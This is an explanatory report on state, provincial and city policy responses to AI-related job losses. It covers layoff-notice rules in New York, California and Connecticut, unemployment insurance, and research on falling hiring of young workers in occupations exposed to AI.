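# How states, provinces and cities have responded to job losses from AI

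## What can states, provinces and cities do when AI costs people their jobs?

States, provinces and cities run many of the public services that people turn to when they lose a job. In the United States, state agencies pay unemployment benefits, local boards run job centers, and state legislatures write much of the law on hiring and firing. Since 2025, some of these governments have begun to adapt their powers to job losses from artificial intelligence (AI). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that California, New York and Connecticut have changed their layoff-notice rules to include AI as a possible reason for layoffs. Congress has not passed a comparable rule. In 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department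 of Labor, and House members introduced a version in June 2026.

A state or city can easily ask employers a question. How much more it can do depends on which powers it holds, and the United States does not divide powers neatly between levels of government.

### Who controls what

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs a weekly benefit for a limited time. Congress set up the system in 1935 and gave states a tax incentive to take part. Federal law charges employers 6% on the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, but forgives up to 5.4 percentage points of that if the state runs a program that meets federal conditions, which every state does. Within those conditions, the state legislature decides who qualifies, how large the weekly benefit is and how many weeks it lasts, and it taxes employers to pay for regular benefits. A legislature could therefore vote for larger benefits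 for people displaced by AI if it could raise the money. It could not use the state's benefit fund to pay for a retraining program, because federal law reserves that fund almost entirely for benefits.

The federal government funds public job training, and local agencies deliver it, mainly under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA). Congress sets the yearly sum, the Department of Labor divides it among the states by formula, and the states pass most of it on to local workforce boards, where employers hold a majority of seats. The boards oversee job centers and pay for courses from approved providers. Part of the money goes specifically to people whose employers cut their positions, whatever the reason. Some states add their own funds, but few could replace the federal share.

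Federal employment laws mostly set minimums. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 generally requires employers with 100 or more full-time workers to give workers and state and local officials 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. This is called a WARN notice, as is a notice under a state's own version of the law. California's version, Cal-WARN, extends to smaller workplaces, covering any establishment that has employed 75 or more people in the past year. Each state also has a team that responds to a notice by visiting the employer and telling workers about benefits and training before their last day.

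Cities hold only the powers their state gives them. A city can spend its own revenue on a pilot program of cash payments or on job training, and it can attach conditions to its contracts and subsidies. Its power to regulate private employers varies by state, and the state legislature can often override a local employment ordinance, which is known as preemption.

Canada divides these responsibilities differently. The federal government runs Employment Insurance, so the province of Ontario cannot raise the weekly benefit. Ontario does design much of its own training with federal money, and it writes the employment law for most private workplaces in the province. Under that law, an employer that dismisses 50 or more people at one establishment within four weeks must give between 8 and 16 weeks' notice, depending on the number dismissed, which is up to twice the American period. The notice rule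 does not cover banks, airlines and telephone companies because they fall under federal labor law, yet banks and telephone companies employ much of the office and call-center staff whose work AI can do.

### Four tools

Reporting rules make employers tell the government, and usually the workers, about a coming layoff and the reason for it. The rules are meant to provide information and time. California's new law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2027, will also require the state's employment department to publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement and study AI's effect on hiring, Giella reported. New York has asked employers about AI in their layoff notices since 2025, and no notice cited it in the first year.

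Income support replaces part of a lost wage. Unemployment insurance is by far the largest form, but it goes only to people with recent earnings. Some cities and counties have tried guaranteed income, which pays a selected group regular cash with no work requirement, usually for a fixed period. Universal basic income would go to everyone in a place, but local pilots almost never cover everyone.

A government can also require employers to pay severance, offer displaced staff other work in the company, train them, or consult them before automating. New Jersey, for example, has required severance pay in mass layoffs since 2023. Such requirements appeal to legislatures because the cost falls on the firm that saves money by cutting the job. But the firm can respond by hiring fewer people in the first place, or by hiring elsewhere.

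Public retraining is meant to move people into fields that are still hiring, through community colleges, WIOA-funded courses or programs designed with employers in one industry. It is the slowest of the four options and the only one aimed directly at getting people into a new job.

Most of these measures apply only after someone loses a job. A WARN notice requires a layoff, an unemployment claim requires past wages, and a company owes severance only to people on its payroll. Retraining and guaranteed income can in principle also reach people who were never hired. So it matters a good deal whether AI is reducing employment through layoffs or through less hiring.

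### How many layoffs come from AI?

Two figures dominate the American discussion, and they look irreconcilable.

The first comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason employers give. From January to November 2026 the total was 692,510, down 41% from the same period of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Giella reported that employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of those cuts, or 21%. In the same period of 2025, they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, less than 5% of the total.

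The monthly figures vary widely. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In November they cited it more often again, this time at insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology companies. A handful of large employers can produce swings of this size. Some of the plans also take years to carry out. Blumenfeld mentions that Procter & Gamble announced in November that it intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such cuts are counted when the company announces them, long before most of the jobs go.

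The second figure comes from the polling company Gallup, which asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe, in their own words, the main reason they had lost the job. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* reports that one percent named AI or automation. Gallup released the result in June 2026 but had collected the answers in February from more than 23,000 workers, 660 of them unemployed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026). Even if all 660 had been laid off, one percent would be only about seven people, so the exact figure deserves little weight, though it is harder to doubt that the share is tiny.

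Challenger's 21% and Gallup's 1% can both be true, and most of the gap disappears when they are measured against the same total. Challenger's figure is a share of announced cuts, which come mainly from companies large enough for their plans to make news. Gallup's is a share of everyone out of work after a layoff, including cooks, roofers and shop assistants whose employers announced nothing. James and Pendell cite the government's count of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. Eleven months at that pace would come to about 21 million, and Challenger's 142,393 is roughly 0.7% of that. This is close to Gallup's figure, though the comparison is crude because the government's number includes people fired for misconduct and some announced cuts have not happened yet.

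The rest of the gap arises because Challenger records what employers say in public, while Gallup records what workers believe. Workers mostly mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, but James and Pendell point out that AI may have shaped such decisions without anyone telling the worker. Employers also have reasons to misstate why they cut jobs. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, describe the charge of "AI washing", that executives blame AI for cuts caused by poor results or by overhiring during the pandemic. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, argued in April that companies are moving the money for certain roles into AI whether or not AI does the work, as Lichtenberg recounted. Such cuts are hard to classify, because an employer might call them AI layoffs while the people who lost their jobs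 would not.

Timing widens the difference a little further. Four in five of Gallup's laid-off respondents had lost their jobs within the previous year, so most of those layoffs came in 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, before the record month of May.

For a state official, 21% is the wrong figure to use in planning a benefits budget, and 1% may be too low for a place with many software companies. Neither figure measures job losses caused by AI, and both leave out jobs that companies never advertise. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, but Lichtenberg stresses that such a total excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The bank's model, which is designed to account for more than announced layoffs, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. For comparison, US employers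 hired 5.5 million people in March.

### The missing first job

Research on payrolls suggests that the change has been in hiring. Most of it sorts occupations by "exposure", roughly the share of tasks that a language model could greatly speed up. Software development and customer service score high, while construction scores very low. Exposure is a forecast that doesn't account for whether any employer has bought the software.

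The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together the firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The study found no broad displacement for workers of all ages combined. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier. The study found no similar gap among older workers.

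The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little increase in departures. It appears in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it alongside their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

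Government records, which are not limited to ADP's clients, show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used records that match workers to employers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. A drop in hiring was again the main cause. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it is a proportion of a workforce that had already shrunk, so the same rate meant fewer hires. Interest-rate shocks might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

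The gap is reasonably well established, but its cause is still uncertain. Young people usually fare worse when employers turn cautious, so *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) checks whether this episode is unusual. It measures the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracts the same measure for workers aged 35 to 44. The recent relative decline is about 16%, compared with about 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, before generative AI was available. In those earlier slumps, exposed industries also shed older workers, which they seem not to have done this time. This difference would be consistent with AI replacing beginners in particular, but the estimate for older workers is too imprecise to settle the question.

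The timing raises another doubt. Frank and colleagues used monthly claims from the states' unemployment insurance programs to estimate the risk of unemployment by occupation. In occupations exposed to AI, the risk began to climb in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and leveled off afterward. The climb closely follows the rise in interest rates, and once they account for rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more. Their LinkedIn data show that graduates from 2021 onward were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. This is strong evidence that the changes did not all begin with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is weaker evidence about 2026, since the claims data end in October 2025 and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the gap still widening in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. The claims data also miss many new graduates,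 the group in question, because they often cannot claim, as Frank and colleagues acknowledge.

The best study to find little effect is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), from Denmark. Unlike most American researchers, they knew who was using AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Then they compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. After two years, the average effect on earnings and hours was indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers more than other workplaces did, which would be hard to explain if chatbots had caused the decline.

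That result should lower confidence that AI explains the whole American gap. But the Danish records stop in December 2024, when most people used AI through a chat window, and the systems that companies can buy at the end of 2026 carry out long pieces of work on their own. Some firm-level evidence also points the other way. Meng and Chen cite American research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites similar findings for British firms with high exposure to AI, as well as falling demand for freelance writing and translation. Layoff notices and ordinary unemployment insurance generally don't cover freelancers or graduates.

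Policies that take effect only when a worker loses a job will mostly not help people who can't find a first one. States can see this problem without settling why first jobs are becoming harder to get.

### Why one place may feel it before another

AI use varies by industry and employer size, so a metropolitan area of software companies and insurers' head offices has more at stake in the short run than a county of farms and small shops. About a quarter of US business establishments used AI in late 2026, but the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Lichtenberg. More than half of establishments with over 250 employees expected to be using AI within six months, while growth in AI use had slowed among those with fewer than ten.

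California employers announced 137,050 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, a fifth of the national total in Blumenfeld's figures, though the state has only about 11% of the country's payroll jobs. The figure covers cuts for all reasons, not just AI, and technology companies announced more of them than any other industry. Using unemployment claims, Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in computer and mathematical occupations rose after ChatGPT's release in Alaska, California and Washington, unlike in most states. They concede that the timing does not rule out AI as a cause there. California's claims data have many gaps, however, which makes the finding less certain for that state.

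AI can also create jobs in different places from where it eliminates them. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the industry's normal trend since 2022. Those jobs are located where the data centers are being built, and they end when construction does. A state could also gain jobs for electricians and lose jobs for marketing assistants in the same year, but be unable to retrain the assistants as electricians.

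Employment law also affects who loses work. Where laws or contracts protect long-serving staff, employers that want fewer people have to stop hiring or dismiss recent hires, so young workers lose out whether or not AI is the cause. Meng and Chen discuss Swedish research that treats seniority rules as an alternative to AI in explaining why young workers fare worse. Their own comparison of US states by union membership and labor law was inconclusive.

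In a small place, one company's decision may be the largest factor in job losses. Employers in Missouri announced 105 job cuts in November 2025 and 10,362 in November 2026, while employers in Ohio announced 1,380 and 15,790. The people who lose these jobs may live elsewhere. James and Pendell found that a quarter of the laid-off workers in Gallup's survey had worked fully remotely, about twice the share among employed people. Remote workers normally claim unemployment insurance in the state where they did the work, including work done at home, so a job cut announced in Ohio can lead to a claim in Tennessee.

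## Why has New York's AI question on layoff notices drawn no admissions?

New York was the first state to ask employers whether technology had played a part in their layoffs. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025, and in March the state's Department of Labor added a checkbox to the form employers use to file a WARN notice. An employer should tick the box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. It must then choose the technology, such as AI or robots, from a second menu, Entrepreneur reported. In Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025), Labor Commissioner Roberta Reardon said the state badly needed this information from employers themselves, and that it would help officials advise workers on which skills to learn.

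New York's WARN law covers more layoffs than the federal one. It applies to private employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state and requires 90 days' notice instead of 60. An employer must file before laying off 25 or more full-time workers if they make up at least a third of the staff at one site, or before laying off 250 whatever their share. It must also file when it closes or relocates a site and 25 or more full-time workers lose their jobs. Employers can't avoid filing by splitting a layoff into small batches, because New York State (2023) requires them to add together the job losses within any 90-day period. Federal law, unlike New York's, doesn't require employers to give a reason for a layoff.

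By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. None of the employers had ticked the box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. All three have discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). In May, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reported that the total was still zero.

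This result covers the form's first year, and employers have blamed AI for layoffs much more often since. *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring economic welfare, reports that Challenger attributed 27,645 job cuts to AI in the first quarter of 2026. That is only about a fifth of Challenger's total through November. Giella repeated the first-year result in December 2026 but gave no figure for later months.

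### If every employer answered honestly

Perhaps AI caused few or none of these layoffs. For a rough calculation, suppose that all 162 employers answered honestly and that each had the same chance, p, of making layoffs to which technology contributed. The probability that none of them would tick the box is then (1 − p)¹⁶². If p is 1%, that is about 20%, so no ticks would be unsurprising. The probability falls to about 4% if p is 2%, and to about 1 in 4,000 if p is 5%.

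Gallup's survey, in which 1% of laid-off workers blamed AI or automation, is thus compatible with New York's result. Employers publicly attributed just under 5% of the cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, which fits much less well. These comparisons are loose because both figures count workers or jobs instead of employers, and New York's filers are not a random sample of American companies. But if the filers answered honestly, New York's result means that technology probably contributed to layoffs at no more than about 2% of them.

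A regional survey suggests that AI caused few layoffs in New York, at least in 2025. Each August the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. The bank's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports that 40% of service firms were using AI. Of those users, 1%, or about four in every thousand service firms, had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. No manufacturer reported such layoffs. Those six months overlap with the first months of the checkbox.

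The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that a year later, 61% of service firms used AI and 4% of those users had laid off workers because of it, or about one in forty service firms overall. Manufacturers again reported no such layoffs. Most companies were not using AI heavily enough to replace a large group of workers at once. At the typical service firm with AI, only 17% of workers used it, and only about 5% of service firms described AI as a major strategic investment.

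These percentages can't be applied directly to WARN filers. Most firms in the survey had no mass layoff, so the share of mass layoffs that involved AI could be well above the share of firms that reported AI layoffs. On the other hand, a firm that let one person go because of AI would count in the survey but would not have to file a notice. The results also vary widely between years. Among service firms using AI, 10% said they had laid off workers because of it in 2024, compared with 1% in 2025. Still, the survey shows that some employers in the region will attribute layoffs to AI when the results appear only as percentages.

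The zero is also doubtful because the question covers all automation. A warehouse that replaces workers with sorting machines should tick the box, and so should an office that replaces clerks with ordinary accounting software. Employers have cut jobs in these ways for decades. Generative AI may plausibly have caused almost none of the 28,300 job losses in the first year, but it is much less plausible that no technology contributed to any of the 750 notices. Either employers read the question narrowly or some of them left the box blank when they should have ticked it.

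### What companies tell investors

Companies may leave the box blank because they fear bad publicity. A company that ticks it tells the state, and potentially reporters, that it replaced people with machines. Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer in Minnesota, told Bloomberg Law before the form changed that this attention might push employers to retrain staff. It could equally push them to cite a different reason for the layoffs.

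But some companies have publicly attributed layoffs to AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economics paper, cites a September 2025 CNBC report in which Salesforce's chief executive confirmed 4,000 layoffs "because I need less heads" with AI. It also cites a December 2025 CNBC report that Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies citing AI for their layoffs that year. Amazon filed in New York without ticking the box. That is suspicious, but it doesn't prove the filing was false, because a notice covers particular jobs at particular sites and Amazon's public explanation may have been about jobs elsewhere.

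Companies were avoiding direct links between AI and layoffs before New York added the checkbox. Fortune (2024) described an "AI two-step", in which companies show investors that AI lets them do more with less but avoid tying it directly to job cuts. When United Parcel Service announced the largest layoffs in its history, its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make them possible. She gave the example of salespeople who could now write proposals without asking pricing experts for help. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected AI to the layoffs.

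Software companies have since drawn a similar distinction. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes HubSpot's chief executive telling employees that about 660 layoffs were "not driven by AI-related efficiencies" but that the company's AI-focused strategy required it to move faster. At monday.com, which is cutting about 620 jobs, a fifth of its workforce, management said it did not intend the layoffs as a direct replacement of employees. Both companies could leave New York's box blank without contradicting what they told their staff.

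Some employers even exaggerate AI's role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of the state's reporting bill, cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the résumé website Resume.org. In it, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". This was a commercial survey, and hiring managers don't usually write a company's statements to investors, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. The survey still casts some doubt on the idea that employers mainly want to hide AI's role.

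Employers may benefit from blaming layoffs on AI when they talk to investors, who may see AI layoffs as a sign of efficiency and layoffs caused by weak sales as a sign of trouble. Telling the Department of Labor brings no such benefit. The person who signs a WARN notice must have authority to bind the company and, under the state's 2023 rules, must attest that everything in it is true. Ticking the AI box might also prompt questions from officials, while a reason such as "economic circumstances" is familiar and hard to dispute.

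This difference in incentives could produce zero admissions in two ways. An employer that replaced workers with AI might boast about it to investors but conceal it from the state. An employer that falsely attributed an ordinary layoff to AI in public would have to leave the box blank on a truthful notice. The Resume.org survey suggests that part of the gap comes from public exaggeration, which weakens the case that the notices understate AI's role. Nobody can tell the two kinds of employer apart from the notices alone.

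### Must employers answer, and what counts?

Hochul originally said she would have the Department of Labor amend its WARN regulations. Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* noted that her proposal gave no guidance on how employers should present the information or what the state would do with it. In March, the state changed the form instead. The legislature did not amend the WARN statute, and National Law Review argues that employers may therefore wonder whether the question is optional.

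The duty is probably firmer than that suggests. The 2023 rules list what a notice to the labor commissioner must contain, ending with "any additional information required by the Commissioner", which seems broad enough to cover a new question. Some lawyers have also read the question as compulsory. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, told employers that they now had to disclose whether automation contributed to layoffs.

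The consequences for an employer that answers wrongly are less clear. The New York State Senate's *Section 860-H*, part of the state's labor law, sets a civil penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to give notice. An employer that files on time but leaves one box blank has given notice, so to penalize the omission the state would have to argue that it made the notice invalid. Some lawmakers want to settle the matter in the statute. The New York State Senate's *artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would require a statement on whether the job losses resulted "in whole or in part" from AI or automation. Separately, supporters of an AI Labor Information Act were urging Hochul in August to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

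Doubt about whether they had to answer can explain why some employers left the box blank, but probably not why all of them did. Among 162 employers, many with specialist lawyers, at least a few must have assumed that they had to answer. The vagueness of the question is a better explanation, because it lets an employer take the duty to answer seriously and still answer no.

The state has not defined "technological innovation or automation", and employers may not know whether to report AI only when it is the sole reason for a layoff or also when it is one of several. Descriptions of the form differ. The National Law Review analysis describes a question about whether technology contributed, which would cover a minor cause. Government Technology describes a list of reasons, including AI, from which employers must choose, and people choosing from a list tend to pick the main reason. Notices have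 cited economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, the sale of a business and relocation. AI could have contributed to any of these without being the first reason the employer thought of.

Suppose an insurer's sales fall, and it lays off 60 claims processors after introducing software that handles half of its routine claims. It might have kept them all if sales had been higher, or laid off only 30 if it hadn't introduced the software. The software contributed to the layoffs, but a manager could honestly blame them on falling sales.

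State officials expected this difficulty. Reardon acknowledged in January 2025 that an AI-related layoff would be hard to define. In the same Bloomberg Law article, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supports this kind of reporting, asked how anyone could attribute the loss of a single job to AI rather than market conditions. The state introduced the AI question two months later without settling either point. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the firm Guardian HR, told Giella that the checkbox would be only a formality until employers have clear guidance.

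### Job losses that require no notice

Even a clear question with honest answers would miss most job losses in New York, because WARN notices cover only roughly 2% of the state's layoffs and discharges. New York has about 6% of the country's payroll jobs, so if its employers dismiss people at the national rate, they make more than 100,000 layoffs and discharges a month. The notices in the first year covered about 2,600 workers a month.

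The thresholds leave out some substantial layoffs. An insurer with 1,000 full-time staff in one office could dismiss 200 people from various departments in January and another 200 in May without filing a notice. Neither group reaches 250 people or a third of the staff, and the two layoffs are too far apart to count together. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), which studies systems that carry out whole sequences of work, predicts that AI will reduce staff gradually in this way more often than through mass layoffs.

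Outsourcing can hide AI's role even when a company files a layoff notice. Suppose a bank installs a chatbot and ends its contract with an outside call center. The bank owes no notice because it has laid off nobody. The call-center company has to lay off its staff, but it can truthfully give the lost contract as the reason, and it may not know why the bank canceled. Self-employed people who lose work to AI don't appear in the notices, because New York's rules exclude them from the workers who must receive notice.

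The largest omission is reduced hiring, because an employer that only stops recruiting doesn't have to file a notice. In the New York Fed's 2025 survey, 12% of service firms using AI said they had hired fewer people because of it, and 1% said they had laid people off. In 2026 the figures were 15% and 4%, but 13% said they had hired more people because of AI, so the net effect on jobs is unclear. Still, reduced hiring was much more common than layoffs in both years, which agrees with the payroll research on young workers. The lack of admissions in New York is no evidence against that research, because a checkbox on layoff notices could not have detected a fall in hiring.

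The Department of Labor could learn more from the notices it already has. Its rules require employers to list every affected worker's name, job title and contact details. Officials could check whether customer-service agents and junior programmers, for example, make up an unusually large share of the 28,300. A large share would show which employers to question first, though it wouldn't prove that AI had replaced the workers. Michael Jakowsky, a New York employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that the department often contacts employers for more information after they file and sometimes audits them. His colleague Felice Ekelman suggested that officials also interview the workers. They might know whether their employer had asked them to test or train the software that later took over their tasks.

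## Would the newer reporting laws reveal more?

New York's checkbox has two weaknesses. Employers can read the question narrowly, and they see it only when a layoff is large enough to require a notice. In 2026 California passed a law with a more precise question. To address the second weakness, New York's legislature passed a bill that would make companies report on AI and jobs every year, whether or not they had laid anyone off. California's law will probably produce better descriptions of a small number of layoffs. New York's bill would cover many more of the jobs that AI affects, but companies would report estimates that the state could hardly check.

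### How California's bill shrank

Senate Bill 951, by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, was originally much stronger. It would have created a law on "technological displacement" separate from Cal-WARN. In the spring of 2026, the bill required 90 days' notice before AI or other automation eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, called this "a notably low threshold", because Cal-WARN requires notice only for layoffs of 50 or more.

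The spring bill would also have protected the affected workers. Those at employers with more than 100 workers would have had a right of first bid on other positions in the company. The employer could not have discharged them during the notice period without "reasonable and substantiated cause". Employers would also have had to notify the state of a hiring cessation, meaning a permanent end to hiring for an occupation because AI or other automation does the work, even if nobody lost a job. The earliest version also covered employers that only reduced their hiring because of AI, according to the Legislative Counsel's digests of the bill.

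Most of this had been removed from the bill by August 31, when the Assembly passed it 56 to 15 and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 10. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 30.

| | Spring 2026 | June 22 | July amendments | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce | 50 workers in 30 days | 50 employees in 30 days | 50 employees in 30 days |
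| AI's part in the layoff | Whole or primary cause | Whole cause | Whole or substantial cause | Whole or substantial cause |
| Right of first bid | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on discharge during notice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hiring cessation | Notice to state and local bodies | Notice to state | Notice to state | State study |

The signed law changes only what employers must put in a layoff notice. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that it leaves Cal-WARN's coverage, notice period and penalties unchanged. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that employers must now send workers written notice if AI is responsible for a mass layoff, but employers already had to send that notice.

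Under SB 951, if AI or other automation was a substantial cause of the job cuts, the notice must carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement". The employer must then give the number, occupations and locations of the jobs it is cutting for that reason, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of technology. The state's Employment Development Department must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide summary every quarter. The July version of the bill would have made employers name the company that developed, sold or leased the product. The signed law doesn't, so an employer could presumably describe the technology only as a "customer-service chatbot".

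### Business objections and labor's replies

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described more specific complaints from other groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, argued that the bill imposed duties on AI layoffs that did not apply to equally large layoffs made for economic reasons. It objected to counting independent contractors, whom Cal-WARN does not cover. It also warned that a company making both kinds of layoffs at once would face conflicting rules about which workers had priority for its vacancies.

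Removing the right of first bid took a useful protection away from workers, but it also removed one incentive for employers to conceal AI's role, which matters for the quality of the data. If workers gain a right to other jobs only when their employer blames AI, the employer has a reason not to blame it.

Local governments were among the critics of the bill, which in its June version covered the state itself, cities, counties and public universities. A coalition led by the Rural County Representatives of California replied that public agencies already had to negotiate with unions over changes to working conditions, and that a right of first bid would conflict with civil service rules on examinations, seniority and rehiring. The League of California Cities and the University of California also opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The signed law applies only to industrial and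 commercial establishments, so California will not collect the same information about clerical jobs in its own offices. The law also leaves out independent contractors, such as freelance writers and translators.

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, answered that the state could not plan a response without reliable local data. It called the bill a "small, but crucial first step" and said researchers could combine the notices with other studies and with information from AI developers. It also argued that the right of first bid would reduce the harm to existing staff. To show that the bill was needed, the federation cited Challenger's count of nearly 72,000 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023. Companies may exaggerate AI's role in public, so the count is better evidence that new data is needed than that AI had already eliminated 72,000 jobs.

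When Newsom signed SB 951, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory. It said the bill would give workers more information about AI layoffs and order a study of hiring. It didn't mention the protections the bill had lost, although its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said unions had to keep pushing for regulation.

### A company that owes no notice

A hypothetical software company has 400 employees at one site in Sacramento. It normally hires 30 junior programmers a year to replace people who leave or are promoted. In early 2027 it ends junior hiring because AI does the work, and lays off 40 testers for the same reason. By the end of the year it employs 70 fewer people than it otherwise would have.

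The company doesn't have to file a notice about AI. Forty layoffs are too few to require a Cal-WARN notice, and employers must include the new details only in notices they already have to file. Ending junior hiring doesn't require a notice either. If the company lays off another 40 people two months later, it still doesn't have to file one, because Cal-WARN counts layoffs within a 30-day period.

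The spring bill would have required the company to give the 40 testers 90 days' notice and the first chance at its other jobs, and to report that it no longer hired junior programmers. The June version would have required only the report about junior programmers, and only if AI was the whole cause.

Even the spring bill could have missed much of the change in hiring that payroll research has found. A company that cut its junior intake from 30 to five would not have ended hiring, and one that paused hiring for a year could have denied that the decision was permanent. The original wording included reduced hiring, so it could have captured more of the change. But employers would have had to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI, which is harder than noticing that they have stopped hiring.

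The signed law leaves these questions to a study. By January 1, 2028, the Employment Development Department must report to the legislature on how AI affects hiring across industries, occupations and regions. The report must include "one or more" of four suggested subjects: a possible requirement that employers give notice when they stop hiring, hiring trends by exposure to AI, the ways businesses use AI, and existing research. The department could therefore meet much of its duty by summarizing published studies. The law gives the department no new power to make employers answer questions for the study.

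California's notices will still reveal some layoffs that New York's cannot. An insurer that dismissed 200 of the 1,000 people in one office could avoid filing a notice in New York, but in California it would have to file one and, if AI was a substantial cause, describe the work AI had taken over.

### Starting dates, and Connecticut's version

The California rules in SB 951 should apply from January 1, 2027. The bill doesn't set a starting date, and California laws generally take effect on the following January 1 unless they specify otherwise, according to the legal summary *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The first quarterly summary of AI layoffs could therefore appear in the spring of 2027. Giella gave the starting date as July 2027, probably taking it from SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day. That law bars employers from relying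 solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and its date is July 1, 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

Connecticut has also added AI to its layoff notices, through Public Act 26-15. The state has no general layoff-notice law, so employers there follow the federal WARN Act, whose thresholds are higher than California's. A layoff of 50 to 499 full-time workers requires notice only if they make up at least a third of the full-time staff at the site, while a layoff of 500 or more always requires it. The insurer that dismissed 200 of its 1,000 employees would not have to file a notice in Connecticut.

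### Newsom's own review

California was also reviewing Cal-WARN under Executive Order N-6-26, which Newsom issued on May 21, 2026. The order told state agencies to prepare for job losses from AI and directed the Labor and Workforce Development Agency to recommend changes to Cal-WARN. The Chamber of Commerce argued against SB 951 on the grounds that the legislature should not impose new duties before the review was complete. Newsom signed the bill anyway, two weeks before some of the order's deadlines. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the new worker protections as building on the order.

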